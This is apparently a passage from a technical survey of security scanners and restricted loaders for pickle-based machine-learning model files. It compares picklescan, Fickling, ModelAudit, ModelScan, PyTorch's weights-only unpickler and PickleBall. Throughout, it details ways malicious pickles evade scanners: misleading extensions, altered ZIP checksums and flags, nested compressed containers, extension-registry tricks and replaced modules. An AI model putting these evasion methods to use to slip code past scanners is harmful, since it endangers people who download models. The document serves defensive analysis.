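GCVE gives both the disclosure date and the CVE record date for some of these flaws. One flaw, involving a PyTorch function, became public on August 26, 2025, the day version 0.0.30 fixed it, but its CVE record appeared more than ten months later. The summer's records therefore don't mean that picklescan had suddenly become worse. But companies that rely on CVE numbers to decide which software to upgrade may have had no warning until the records appeared.

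Snyk had counted 63 flaws in picklescan by the time of version 1.0.5, released on July 1, 2026. The total includes mistakes in reading files as well as dangerous functions missing from the blocklist. Snyk lists no known flaws in version 1.0.5, but that is weak evidence that it has none. In January 2026, Snyk also listed none in version 1.0.0, which had just come out, but it later listed six.

### How scanners handle the published gadgets now

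Ali and Case took 15 ways of calling a dangerous function from Liu and colleagues' work and tested newer versions of the scanners on them. Five used functions that any blocklist would name, such as `eval` and `exec`. The other ten were gadgets, four from Python's standard library and six from NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. Ali and Case also tested Fickling and another open-source scanner, ModelAudit.

| Scanner | Plain functions caught (of 5) | Gadgets caught (of 10) | Total (of 15) |
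|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| picklescan 1.0.4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

All four scanners caught the five plain functions, so the totals make the weaker scanners look better than they are. ModelScan caught only two of the ten gadgets and missed all four from the standard library.

picklescan had improved a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' test, version 0.0.26 had caught only one of these ten gadgets. Version 1.0.4 caught six, including all four from the standard library, and its remaining misses were in NumPy and SymPy. This fits the pattern of its advisories, since people had spent more than a year reporting missing functions and the maintainer had kept adding them. But all ten gadgets were already public, so the test mostly measures how well each scanner had caught up.

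ModelAudit and Fickling had the two highest scores. ModelAudit missed only one file, on which it hung without giving a result. In a separate test by Ali and Case, however, ModelAudit wrongly flagged 91 of 252 harmless models, and Fickling flagged all 252.

Malicious files on Hugging Face also call functions that the blocklists omit. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models uploaded there between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and 19 of them were plain pickle files. All four scanners can open plain pickles, so a miss most likely comes from a gap in the blocklist, not trouble unpacking the file. picklescan caught 9 of the 19 and ModelScan caught 3. The functions missing from their lists included some that connect to mail and file-transfer servers. Fickling caught all 19, and ModelAudit caught 16 and hung on the other three.

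## Files that the scanner and the loader read differently

A scanner with a complete blocklist would still miss a malicious pickle if it never found the pickle inside the file, or if it decoded different instructions from the ones the loader runs. A parser differential occurs when a scanner and a loader read the same bytes differently. JFrog argues that picklescan has to interpret every file exactly as PyTorch does, because any difference could let malicious code through.

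A difference between the scanner and the loader helps an attacker when the loader runs something that the scanner skipped or could not read. If the scanner reads something that the loader skips, the worst outcome is a false alarm. The dangerous case happens easily because loaders tend to be lenient. Their developers want old, unusual and slightly damaged files to open, since users complain when a model doesn't load. A scanner's developers usually write their own unpacking code or use a general-purpose library, and that code may be stricter or support fewer formats than the loader.

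The table sorts picklescan's published flaws of this type by the step at which its reading departed from PyTorch's.

| Step | Flaw in picklescan | Fixed by version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the format | Skipped files with unfamiliar extensions inside an archive (CVE-2025-1889) | 0.0.23 |
| Choosing the format | Treated a plain pickle as a PyTorch file because of its extension (CVE-2025-10155) | 0.0.31 |
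| Unpacking | Stopped when an archive gave two names for one file (CVE-2025-1944) | 0.0.23 |
| Unpacking | Missed files whose flag bits someone had altered (CVE-2025-1945) | 0.0.23 |
| Unpacking | Stopped at a wrong checksum (CVE-2025-10156) | 0.0.31 |
| Reading opcodes | Left the first opcode out of its search for STACK_GLOBAL's names | 0.0.27 |
| Reading opcodes | Expected PyTorch's identifying number to appear as a plain integer (CVE-2026-53875) | 1.0.3 |

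Since PyTorch 2.6, `torch.load` has by default blocked callables that are not on its allowlist. The PyTorch attacks described here therefore mostly threaten people who use an older version or have turned that restriction off.

### Choosing the format

`torch.load` identifies a file's format from its contents and ignores its name, but picklescan checked the extension first. If a file ended in `.bin` or `.pt`, picklescan used its code for PyTorch's formats, which failed on a plain pickle. According to Miggo's *GHSA-jgw4-cr84-mqxg*, the scanning function then returned an error without trying its ordinary pickle scan. An attacker could therefore evade the scan just by giving a malicious pickle one of those extensions.

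Corgea's *Picklescan Bypass is Possible via File Extension Mismatch* recommends trying the ordinary pickle scan whether or not the PyTorch scan succeeds. The patch removed the early return. This fix is more reliable than improving the scanner's guess at the file format, because the result no longer depends on that guess.

Picklescan reported an error, not a clean result, for the pickle in GCVE's *PickleScan Security Bypass Using Misleading File Extension* (2025). The file passed only if a person or program treated the error as permission to continue, so GCVE's description of the pickle as "incorrectly considered safe" is not strictly accurate.

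CVE-2025-1889 was harder to notice because it involved no error. picklescan used file extensions to decide which files inside a PyTorch archive were pickles. According to Sonatype, an attacker could add a second, malicious pickle with an unusual extension, which picklescan would skip but `torch.load` would still load. PyTorch normally starts with `data.pkl`, so something in that file has to direct PyTorch to the hidden pickle. Fluid Attacks' *Remote File Inclusion In picklescan* recommends checking `data.pkl` for calls that load another file, scanning every file in the archive, and recognising pickles by their first bytes.

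Most modern pickles begin with the PROTO opcode, as the `print` pickle does, so a scanner can recognize them by their first bytes. The oldest versions of the protocol don't use this opcode, so a file without it may still be a pickle.

### Damaged archives

A ZIP archive records some facts about each file twice, once in a header just before the file's data and again in a directory at the end of the archive. These facts include the file's name, a checksum for detecting damage, and flag bits that indicate properties such as whether the file is encrypted. The two records normally match, but they can differ.

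picklescan originally opened archives with `zipfile`, the ZIP library that comes with Python. When the two names for a file differ, `zipfile` raises an error, as Corgea's *Zip Exploit Crashes Picklescan But Not PyTorch* describes. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which ignores the mismatch. An attacker could therefore make an archive that stopped picklescan but still loaded. Altered flag bits had a similar effect, since picklescan no longer detected the pickle and PyTorch still loaded it.

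The maintainer responded by making picklescan more tolerant. Miggo's *GHSA-w6mr-mj53-x258* reports that version 0.0.23 replaced the standard reader with the class `RelaxedZipFile`. Fluid Attacks' *Insufficient data authenticity validation In picklescan* had recommended using a more tolerant reader and scanning every embedded file regardless of its flags.

Picklescan's relaxed ZIP reader still verified checksums. PyTorch's developers build its ZIP library with that check switched off, so a file with a wrong checksum stopped picklescan but still loaded in PyTorch. JFrog reported this in June 2025, and picklescan 0.0.31 fixed it.

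OSV's *GHSA-mjqp-26hc-grxg* (2025), the advisory for the checksum flaw, demonstrates the flaw with an existing public text-embedding model from Jina AI. The advisory presents the model as having a bad checksum, not as an attack. Hugging Face's copy of picklescan also failed on the model, but people could still download it. A damaged archive is therefore not good evidence of an attack, and a scanner that rejected every damaged archive would block some working models.

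Liu and colleagues systematically listed the places where picklescan, ModelScan and the libraries they depend on raise an error. They then built files to trigger those errors and kept the ones that a machine learning framework still loaded, a method they call exception-oriented programming. It produced nine working cases. Two affected both scanners' own code, one affected only ModelScan's, and six came from `zipfile`.

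Seven of the nine cases defeated all four scanners in the study, so at least four of the six `zipfile` cases must have. One of the scanners was picklescan 0.0.26, which already had the relaxed reader. The maintainer had removed some checks that PyTorch doesn't make, but the reader still contained others.

### Compressed and nested containers

A scanner can also fail on a valid file because it doesn't know how to unpack it. Liu and colleagues use the term "loading path" for a sequence of unpacking and decoding steps that leads to a pickle. They looked for these paths with CodeQL, a program that traces how data moves through source code. They followed each framework's public loading functions to Python's pickle loader, or to functions such as `torch.load`, which they also counted as endpoints because one framework often passes a file to another. They then read the code and built a test file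 for each path.

The researchers found 22 paths in five frameworks: PyTorch; NumPy; Joblib, which people often use to save scikit-learn models; TensorFlow and its companion Keras, which the researchers counted as one; and NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models.

| Layers around the pickle, from the outside in | Paths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | An uncompressed Joblib file |
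| Archive | 2 | PyTorch's usual ZIP file |
| Compression | 6 | A Joblib file compressed with gzip |
| Compression, archive | 1 | An older PyTorch file in a compressed deployment package |
| Archive, compression | 6 | A compressed Joblib file in a NeMo archive |
| Archive, archive | 4 | A NumPy archive in a Keras file |
| Compression, archive, archive | 2 | A PyTorch ZIP file in a compressed deployment package |

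Each test file called a function on every blocklist, so a scanner could miss it only by failing to reach the pickle. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22 paths. Protect AI's online scanner did best, but it handled only three paths, and not always completely. For example, ModelScan could open some ZIP files containing a pickle, but not a Keras file of that type.

Fixing the 22 paths would take somewhat less work than it may appear, because twelve of them come from Joblib's six compression methods, used either alone or inside a NeMo archive. A scanner that could decompress all six and open archives inside archives would cover most of the list. Joblib's compression is also an ordinary option when saving a model, so supporting it would help with harmless files too.

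PyTorch's developers deprecated the old TAR format in version 1.6 and no longer provide a way to save such files, but `torch.load` still opens them. Ali and Case found a real attack that used this format, and they know of no earlier one. On March 27, 2026, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that gave the attacker a remote command line on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, during which none of the site's scanners detected it. The repository described a model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes, so a simple size check would have given grounds for suspicion.

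#### How the frameworks' maintainers replied

A framework's developers can also close a loading path by changing the loader, which protects their users whichever scanner they use. Liu and colleagues reported several paths to the frameworks' developers. In version 3.9.0, Keras's developers closed the path through a nested NumPy archive, but the developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, replied that their packages contain PyTorch files by design.

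NVIDIA closed the path from NeMo to Joblib but postponed work on the path from NeMo to PyTorch for a year. It acknowledged the problem but said it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable". NeMo also turns off PyTorch's newer restriction on callables so that its own models keep loading. These replies are understandable, since a package that contains a model has to be able to load it. But the loaders will go on accepting these containers, so scanners have to support them.

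Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after reports about compressed Joblib files and nested ZIP archives.

#### A later test of the loading paths

Ali and Case ran the same versions of the four open-source scanners from their gadget test on ten loading cases from Liu and colleagues' work. Each file tried to read a private login key.

| Test file | ModelScan | picklescan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
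|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed Joblib file | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Five compressed Joblib files | Missed all | Missed all | Missed all | Missed all |
| PyTorch ZIP file | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| PyTorch TAR file | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| NumPy file containing a pickle | Caught | No result | Caught | Caught |
| Pickle using the STACK_GLOBAL error | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
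| Total caught (of 10) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The scanners had improved much less on these files than on gadgets. Fickling caught all 15 files in the gadget test but only three of the ten here, and no scanner caught a compressed Joblib file. However, five of the ten cases test compressed Joblib files, so a single improvement could raise any scanner's total by five.

Two of the results should be treated with caution. ModelScan missed a normal PyTorch ZIP file even though Liu and colleagues had found that an earlier version could open that format, so something about this sample may be responsible. The missing result for picklescan may reflect the test setup, since picklescan can scan NumPy's `.npy` files only if the user has installed NumPy separately.

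Qin and colleagues got a similar result with seven of Liu and colleagues' loading-path files. ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling could not scan any of them.

### Reading the opcodes

A scanner that finds the right pickle can still decode it incorrectly. For example, picklescan and ModelScan search backwards for STACK_GLOBAL's two names. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) explains that this search stopped one position too early and missed the opcode at position 0. If one of the names was there, the scanner found only the other and raised an error.

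This mistake was hard to notice with ordinary pickles. In the `print` pickle, position 0 holds PROTO, so the search misses nothing by skipping it. But a pickle written by hand can start with a name, and Python still loads it. picklescan's maintainer extended the search by one position in version 0.0.27, released no later than August 2025. ModelScan 0.8.8 still missed the sample in Ali and Case's retest.

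#### The magic number

PyTorch's older format begins with a pickle that contains a magic number, a fixed value that identifies the file as PyTorch's. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2873* (2026), picklescan looked for this number among the integers written in the pickle. PyTorch instead runs the pickle and checks the value it returns. A pickle can return the right number by calling a function that produces it, without containing the number itself. Picklescan found no magic number in such a file and stopped with an error, while PyTorch accepted the file and loaded the rest.

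PyTorch's format check is risky because it runs a pickle from the file before determining whether the file is in a format PyTorch should open. picklescan can't copy this behaviour because it must not run anything.

Version 1.0.3 fixed the flaw. OSV lists every earlier version as affected, including those that fell back to an ordinary pickle scan when the PyTorch scan failed, which suggests that the earlier repair did not cover this case. Liu and colleagues had described the flaw in both picklescan and ModelScan in August 2025. An advisory followed on February 18, 2026 (GitLab, *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2*, 2026), and the CVE record is dated June 17 (OSV, *CVE-2026-53875*, 2026).

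#### More than one pickle

Loaders differ in how many pickles they run from one file. Python's basic loading function reads one pickle and ignores what follows, while PyTorch reads five from a file in its older format. Ali and Case attribute some of ModelScan's misses in another test to its stopping too early in files with several STOP opcodes. A scanner that reads to the end of the file may flag a pickle that some loaders would never run, but this is less harmful than missing one that a loader does run.

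Ali and Case also found that picklescan missed some pickles hidden as data inside other pickles. The PyPI package *modelaudit-picklescan*, a standalone scanner taken from ModelAudit, searches strings and byte fields for pickles, including those in common text encodings, to a default depth of two. A loader has no such limit, so the scanner has to report when it reaches that depth.

#### The extension registry

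Most pickles import a callable by name, but the opcodes EXT1, EXT2 and EXT4 import one by number. Python looks up the number in the extension registry, a table that its `copyreg` module maintains. This saves space when a program uses the same class many times.

Qin and colleagues noticed that a pickle can change the registry while it loads. It can assign a number to a dangerous function and then import the function by that number, so the function's name never appears as an import. A scanner that looked up the number in the registry on its own computer would also get the wrong answer, because the pickle changes the registry only when it runs.

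Qin and colleagues built two test files that used this method. ModelScan scanned both and found nothing wrong. Fickling could not scan either because of a bug in how it reads binary data. picklescan flagged the unfamiliar import of `copyreg` but did not identify which function the pickle would obtain. They count this as a detection, but if picklescan labelled the import only "suspicious", an automatic check would have let both files through.

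Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tracks changes to the registry. modelaudit-picklescan instead flags the extension opcodes themselves, which is simpler and probably enough for model files, since they have little reason to depend on a registry that may differ between computers.

### Files that break partway through

The pickle machine executes each opcode as it reaches it, without first checking that the rest of the file is valid. If the last byte of the `print` pickle, which should be STOP, were not a valid opcode, Python would still call `print` at byte 42 and display "hello". It would report an error only at byte 44.

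ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face and reported them in February 2025 under the name nullifAI. Their harmful instructions came early in the pickle and ran before the file failed to parse. A victim would see a failed load and could easily mistake it for a damaged download.

A scanner that discards its findings when it meets an invalid opcode will miss malicious code placed before that opcode, even though it has already read that code. The remedy is to keep every import found before the invalid opcode and judge those imports as usual. This works well for pickles because they have no branches or loops, so the loader will have run the same opcodes by the time it reaches the invalid one.

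When a scanner fails partway through a file, its partial findings are enough only if the loader fails at the same place. In one of Liu and colleagues' nine cases, ModelScan stopped at an opcode it did not recognise, but a framework could still load the file. Anything after that opcode would run without ModelScan having examined it. Keeping the partial findings is useful, but the scanner also has to report that it did not finish.

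### What to do when a scan fails

Many of the flaws above caused the scanner to return an error rather than a clean result. The file then gets through only if the system fails open, meaning that it accepts files the scanner could not check.

picklescan gives a separate exit code for a failed scan, so a company can fail closed by rejecting any file that produces it. The printed summary is easier to misread. In OSV's example of the magic number flaw, picklescan prints an error and then a summary that ends with zero infected files and zero dangerous imports. The summary also gives the number of scanned files as zero, but a program that looked only for infected files would accept the model.

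Liu and colleagues count a scanner crash as a successful bypass, and Ali and Case's table does not distinguish a scanner that reported a failure from one that passed the file. A company that rejected every file whose scan failed would have stopped some of these attacks, but neither study shows how many.

#### Failing closed

JFrog recommends removing a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason. Depending on the scanner, this policy could remove many harmless files. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on 685 pickle-based files from popular Hugging Face repositories, and found no malicious behaviour when they inspected the files. ModelScan could not scan 30.5% of them, compared with 1.6% for picklescan and 0.4% for Fickling. Hugging Face had no scan result for any of these files, so they were probably harder to scan than most. Even so, the policy looks practical with picklescan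 but very disruptive with ModelScan.

modelaudit-picklescan has this policy built in. It gives each file a status, which shows whether the scan finished, and a separate verdict. According to its developers, the verdict can be "clean" only if the scan finished and found nothing. If the scanner runs out of time, meets a parsing error or exceeds one of its limits, the file cannot get that verdict. This is a better design than a count of infected files, because a program that reads only the verdict will still notice a failed scan.

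Failing closed doesn't help when a scanner misses something without raising an error. picklescan raised no error when it skipped a pickle with an unusual extension, and ModelScan raised none when it misread the extension registry. To cover skipped files, a scanner has to list unrecognised files as unscanned instead of leaving them out of the result.

#### Scanning every file as a pickle

A scanner could ignore names and formats and try to decode every file as a pickle. This is simple to implement and would have dealt with both extension flaws.

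A scanner that tries to read every file in a PyTorch archive as a pickle cannot easily fail closed, that is, reject a model whenever decoding fails. Most of the files contain raw numbers, which usually produce a decoding error within a few bytes. The scanner has to treat those errors as normal or it would reject every model. But a deliberately broken pickle also produces a decoding error, so the scanner needs some way to tell the two apart. One option is to ignore an error only if the scanner found no import before it.

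This approach also doesn't help with compression, because the bytes of a compressed pickle don't look like opcodes before decompression. The scanner still has to support each container format, and its developers have to add new ones as the frameworks change.

#### Letting the real loader find the pickle

DITTO uses the framework's own unpacking code instead of a separate copy. It calls a function such as `torch.load`, lets it open the archive, and intercepts each pickle just before Python would run it. If the loader accepts a wrong checksum or an old TAR file, DITTO does too. In Qin and colleagues' benchmark of 1,051 models, DITTO scanned every file, including the seven that the other scanners could not open.

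ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, also uses the real loader, but it is a dynamic analysis tool, so the malicious code runs. It caught all ten files in the loading test.

Using the real loader removes most of the differences in format and unpacking, and it is the only one of the three remedies that doesn't require the scanner's developers to anticipate each new container. However, the scanner then needs every supported framework installed and has to intercept every way a framework can start the pickle machine. Using the real loader also exposes the framework's unpacking code to hostile files, so a bug in that code could let an attacker harm the scanner.

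The scanner also has to choose the right loader. By default, DITTO selects one from the file's extension, which brings back some of the uncertainty behind picklescan's extension flaws. Users can name the loading function instead, and someone about to open a model usually knows which one they will call. But people may open the same upload from a model hub with different libraries or versions of a library, so the hub would have to scan each file once for every loader that might accept it to get the full benefit of this method.

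## Allowlists and restricted loaders

A scanner can apply an allowlist, a list of approved callables, before anyone loads the file. A restricted loader applies one during loading, checking each import as it runs the pickle. Because the same program checks and runs the file, there can be no parser differential between the two steps.

Rejecting unknown callables changes what happens when the list contains a mistake.

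| Mistake | With a blocklist | With an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| The list lacks an entry it should have | A malicious file may pass | A harmless file fails |
| The list has an entry it should not have | A harmless file triggers a warning | A malicious file may pass |

Both kinds of list probably omit entries more often than they include wrong ones, so a blocklist tends to miss attacks and an allowlist tends to refuse harmless models. An allowlist also stops undiscovered gadgets, and its developers only have to review the entries they add.

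Fickling's developers built its allowlist by reviewing the imports of popular models, and PyTorch's developers listed what their own library needs. PickleBall, a research system, generates a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code.

### Fickling's allowlist

Trail of Bits set four conditions for approving an import. It must not run code or lead to code running, read or change the attributes of other objects (which excludes `getattr`), fetch further Python objects, or start another deserialization, such as loading a second pickle. After studying published attacks, the company concluded that a pickle with only such imports cannot carry an exploit. The conditions don't mention reading files or opening network connections, so a reviewer who applied them literally might approve a function that leaks data.

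To build Fickling's allowlist, Trail of Bits collected 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories. Most of them used the same few imports, so a short list covered most files. Adding one line at the start of a program replaces Python's usual pickle loader with Fickling's, which raises an error at any import outside the list. *Fickling*, the package's documentation on PyPI, explains how users can approve additional imports and warns them to make sure these are safe.

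In Trail of Bits' own test, this version of Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The testers made the malicious files by injecting attacks into clean models, and the clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories. Trail of Bits doesn't state whether the clean files were separate from the 3,000 used to build the allowlist. If they overlapped, the 99% figure would be too high.

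### Why Fickling flags most harmless models

Pradhan and colleagues got a very different result when they ran Fickling 0.1.5 on 3,000 harmless models taken from the most liked text-generation models on Hugging Face. Fickling flagged 2,834 of them, or 94.5%, and crashed on another 24.

The two tests measured different parts of Fickling. Trail of Bits tested the load-time allowlist, while Pradhan and colleagues tested the general safety check, which reads a pickle and grades how dangerous it looks. Fickling's documentation describes the two separately.

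One rule in the general check, NonStandardImports, appears to cause most of the false alarms. According to an advisory reproduced by Miggo, the rule ignores modules from Python's standard library. Its name and this behaviour suggest that it warns about imports from anywhere else, including PyTorch. Pradhan and colleagues found that the 15 imports Fickling flagged most often were all on PyTorch's own allowlist, which fits this explanation. When they added that allowlist to Fickling's, only 4 models still received the stronger warning, but another 2,370 received a milder one from a separate analysis of how the pickle uses its values.

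The same rule may partly explain Fickling's perfect score in Ali and Case's gadget test, because most of those gadgets were outside the standard library.

### PyTorch's weights-only unpickler

PyTorch added a restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, in version 1.13 in late 2022. The code change that introduced it, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, allowed Python's basic types, ordered dictionaries, tensors and a few related PyTorch types. Users had to turn the loader on until version 2.6 made it the default.

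According to PyTorch's documentation, its restricted unpickler does not import anything while it reads a pickle. When a pickle references a callable, the unpickler looks up the name in a fixed dictionary and raises an error if it isn't there. `print` is not in the dictionary, so a pickle that references it fails to load. Because the unpickler imports nothing, a pickle also can't run a module's top-level code by triggering the module's first import.

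The unpickler also restricts what a pickle can do with objects after they are built. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, BUILD works only on tensors, parameters (the tensors that training adjusts) and ordered dictionaries, and the opcodes that append items work only on lists. Without these limits, an attacker might alter an approved object in a harmful way.

Users and library developers can add their own classes to the dictionary. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a function that does this for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large language models. Anyone who calls it relies on NVIDIA to have checked those classes.

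#### How many models it rejects

Kellas and colleagues selected the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles, and could analyse 1,426 of them. They listed the callables in each file without loading it and compared them with PyTorch's default allowlist. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model used a callable not on the allowlist. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in March 2025.

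Only 36 callables caused all these rejections, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. PyTorch's developers could in principle review all 36, although some may be too dangerous to approve.

Other samples give very different rates. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, the unpickler rejected 54 of the 3,000 harmless models, or 1.8%. They had selected text-generation models stored under PyTorch's conventional file name, and such files usually contain little besides weights. When Kellas and colleagues tested 252 harmless models from 16 libraries that define their own model classes, the unpickler rejected 95, or 37.7%, all from four of the libraries. How much the restriction inconveniences someone therefore depends mainly on which library they use. Many people who load language models will never notice it, while YOLO users will run into it immediately.

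#### What happens after a rejection

When a restricted loader rejects a model, people often turn the protection off. For example, flair, a library for analysing text, has a model that finds names in English sentences and has been downloaded more than a million times. The model needs callables that aren't on PyTorch's allowlist, so flair's loading function switches off the weights-only unpickler for the user. The user then has to rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read through the model's operations and flair's source code to confirm that the model was harmless.

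Library upgrades can cause rejections too. Promptfoo, the company behind ModelAudit, reports that saving the same model with different tools, or after upgrading Python, can change the instructions in the file. An allowlist that accepts the model under Python 3.10 might flag it under 3.13. Someone therefore has to maintain the list even if no one attacks it.

### How PickleBall derives a policy

PickleBall creates a separate allowlist, called a policy, for each library's model class. It assumes that a harmless pickle only needs callables that help rebuild the model and the objects inside it. The program that saved the model is usually unavailable, but the library's source code shows what a model of that class should contain.

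The following code is a simplified version of an example by Kellas and colleagues.

```python
class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights, (self.filename,))

class Model:
    def __init__(self, weights: Tensor):
        self.weights = weights
```

A `Model` contains a `Tensor`, and the `__reduce__` method tells Python to rebuild the tensor by calling `read_weights` with a file name.

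PickleBall keeps a queue of classes to examine, starting with the model class. It checks whether each class defines `__reduce__`. If one does, PickleBall takes the callable that the method returns and adds it to the lists of what the pickle may import and what it may call. It then adds the types of the callable's arguments, and of any saved state, to the queue.

If the class has no `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the class itself to the allowed imports. It then queues the types of the class's attributes. It also queues the subclasses, because an attribute that should hold a `Tensor` may hold a more specialised kind of tensor.

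| Class examined | Allowed imports gain | Allowed invocations gain | Queue gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | `Model` | Nothing | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | `read_weights` | `read_weights` | Nothing, because a file name is plain text |

The queue is now empty, so the policy is complete. PickleBall never queues the same class twice, so the process always ends, even if two classes refer to each other.

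Finding out the types is the difficult part, because Python doesn't require programmers to declare them and lets a program add attributes to an object at any time. PickleBall relies on an existing code-analysis tool, Joern, which sometimes infers too many types and sometimes too few. Extra types make the policy allow callables that no model needs, while missing types may cause harmless models to fail.

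The resulting policies are broad. Models made with sentence_transformers, a popular text library, used 5 different imports and 2 callables, but the policy allowed 1,087 imports and 61 callables. Part of this excess comes from reusing PyTorch's allowlist for parts of PyTorch that the analysis could not handle. The policy lists imports and callables separately, which limits the risk from the extra imports because a pickle can call only the 61 listed callables.

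### How PickleBall enforces the policy

PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module with a version that enforces the policy. If a pickle requests an import outside the policy, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder on the stack and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. With the `print` pickle, it would supply the placeholder at byte 30 and raise the error when REDUCE tried to call it at byte 42, so "hello" would never be printed.

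This delay helps because many models contain objects that nobody uses after training. Some flair models, for example, store training details that the analysis did not anticipate, but twelve of them still loaded because nothing used those details. Kellas and colleagues evaluated the models that loaded with placeholders on larger test sets, and the results matched those from the ordinary loader.

PickleBall also prevents BUILD from changing an object's recorded name or module. Otherwise an attacker could import a callable from the longer list and relabel it as one from the shorter list.

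### How well PickleBall worked

PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 for PyTorch's unpickler. A model counted as loaded only if it also gave the same output on a test input as it did with the ordinary loader.

| Library | Models | Loaded by PyTorch's unpickler | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
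| YOLO11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. It loaded 182 of the 189 models from other libraries. Kellas and colleagues blame the YOLO failures on inconsistent names. For example, a policy approved `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but the model called the same class `models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues point to YOLO models' use of custom and potentially harmful callables such as `getattr`, a harder problem that better name matching would not solve.

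The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but failed later, when the library opened a second pickle that the policy did not cover.

Both restricted loaders blocked all 84 malicious models in the dataset. Scanners had already found 82 on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. All 84 called functions that no model needs, so any reasonable allowlist should stop them. Nobody had designed them to get past an allowlist, so the result is only weak evidence of how well an allowlist would block models that were.

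PickleBall adds little delay. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds and is needed only when a library changes. Enforcing the policy added a median of 1.75% to the time spent running the pickle. The manual work is a bigger obstacle. The researchers had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them. Someone also has to specify which model class to expect, so Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests of thousands of models. It would be easiest to use if each library's maintainers published a policy with every release.

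### What approved callables can still do

An allowlist controls which callables a pickle can use but places few limits on how the pickle uses them. In the example above, the policy has to approve `read_weights`, but the file name comes from the pickle, so an attacker could make the function open a different file. An attacker might also combine several approved callables to do something none of them could do alone.

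PickleBall is more exposed to this than Fickling's allowlist, at least in principle. Trail of Bits assessed whether each import could do harm, whereas PickleBall allows imports based only on whether the library needs them, and a library can need a dangerous function.

Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combined approved callables in this way. They cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues on breaking restricted loaders in ordinary software. When a loader blocked chains of attribute lookups, as PyTorch's and PickleBall's do, Huang and colleagues had to inspect the approved callables by hand. A language model could now do much of that inspection, for defenders as well as attackers. A developer can examine 61 callables far more thoroughly than the tens of thousands of functions they would have to consider for a blocklist.

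According to PyTorch's change history, its developers added a description of their unpickler's limitations to their security policy and the `torch.load` documentation in October 2025.

### Flaws in Fickling's safety check

At least six advisories about Fickling appeared between January and July 2026. Most concern its general safety check, which depends on a blocklist for Python standard library modules and has the same kinds of gaps as picklescan.

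In January, the maintainers added five standard modules to the blocklist after a report in OSV's *GHSA-q5qq-mvfm-j35x* (2026). A February report, OSV's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (2026), attributed a bypass of all five ways of running the check to a combination of REDUCE and BUILD. The maintainers replied that their analysis was working as intended, and they added the missing modules to the blocklist. OSV's *CVE-2026-14534* (2026), published in July, describes three more missing modules.

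Two other flaws hid parts of a pickle from the check, so a longer list would not have solved either problem. Fickling translates the pickle into Python code and then analyses the translation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22612* (2026) reports that the translation left out some imports of built-in functions. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026), calls made with OBJ, an older opcode that creates objects, could also disappear if the pickle discarded the result.

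The most revealing flaw disabled MLAllowlist, a step in the general check that was supposed to catch imports the blocklist had missed. OSV's *CVE-2026-14535* (2026) explains that an earlier step recorded every import it examined, whether or not it found a problem. MLAllowlist used the same record to avoid duplicate reports, so it skipped every import. Although each step worked correctly by itself, together they let a pickle call functions from any standard module missing from the blocklist and still receive the verdict "likely safe". Fickling's own loading function, `fickling.load()`, accepted that verdict and ran the file.

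Version 0.1.12 fixed the flaw, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026). SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-14535*, an AI-generated summary that reproduces the patch, shows that the maintainers removed MLAllowlist from the default check. If that is right, the default check still relies on a blocklist for standard modules, and people who want an allowlist must turn on the load-time version.

Fickling's load-time allowlist is not among the five ways of running the check named in the February reports. It checks each import as the pickle runs, so it should also be unaffected by errors in the translation. However, a user who reads that Fickling has an allowlist could easily call the general check and assume it offers the same protection.

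### When an approved name leads to replaced code

An allowlist approves names, but what a name refers to in Python depends on the modules on the user's computer. If an allowlist includes `print` and the user has installed a package that replaces `print` with a different function, the loader would accept the name and let the pickle call the replacement.

Pradhan and colleagues tested this idea in ShadowPickle, a set of three attacks published in July 2026. For each attack, they modified 1,000 popular harmless models from Hugging Face and confirmed that the models still loaded and the added code ran. They tested the weights-only unpickler from PyTorch 2.9.1.

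| Source of the harmful function | Models stopped by PyTorch's unpickler (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| A public package that can run commands | 1,000 |
| A Python file supplied with the model | 1,000 |
| A package that replaces a standard Python module | 39 |

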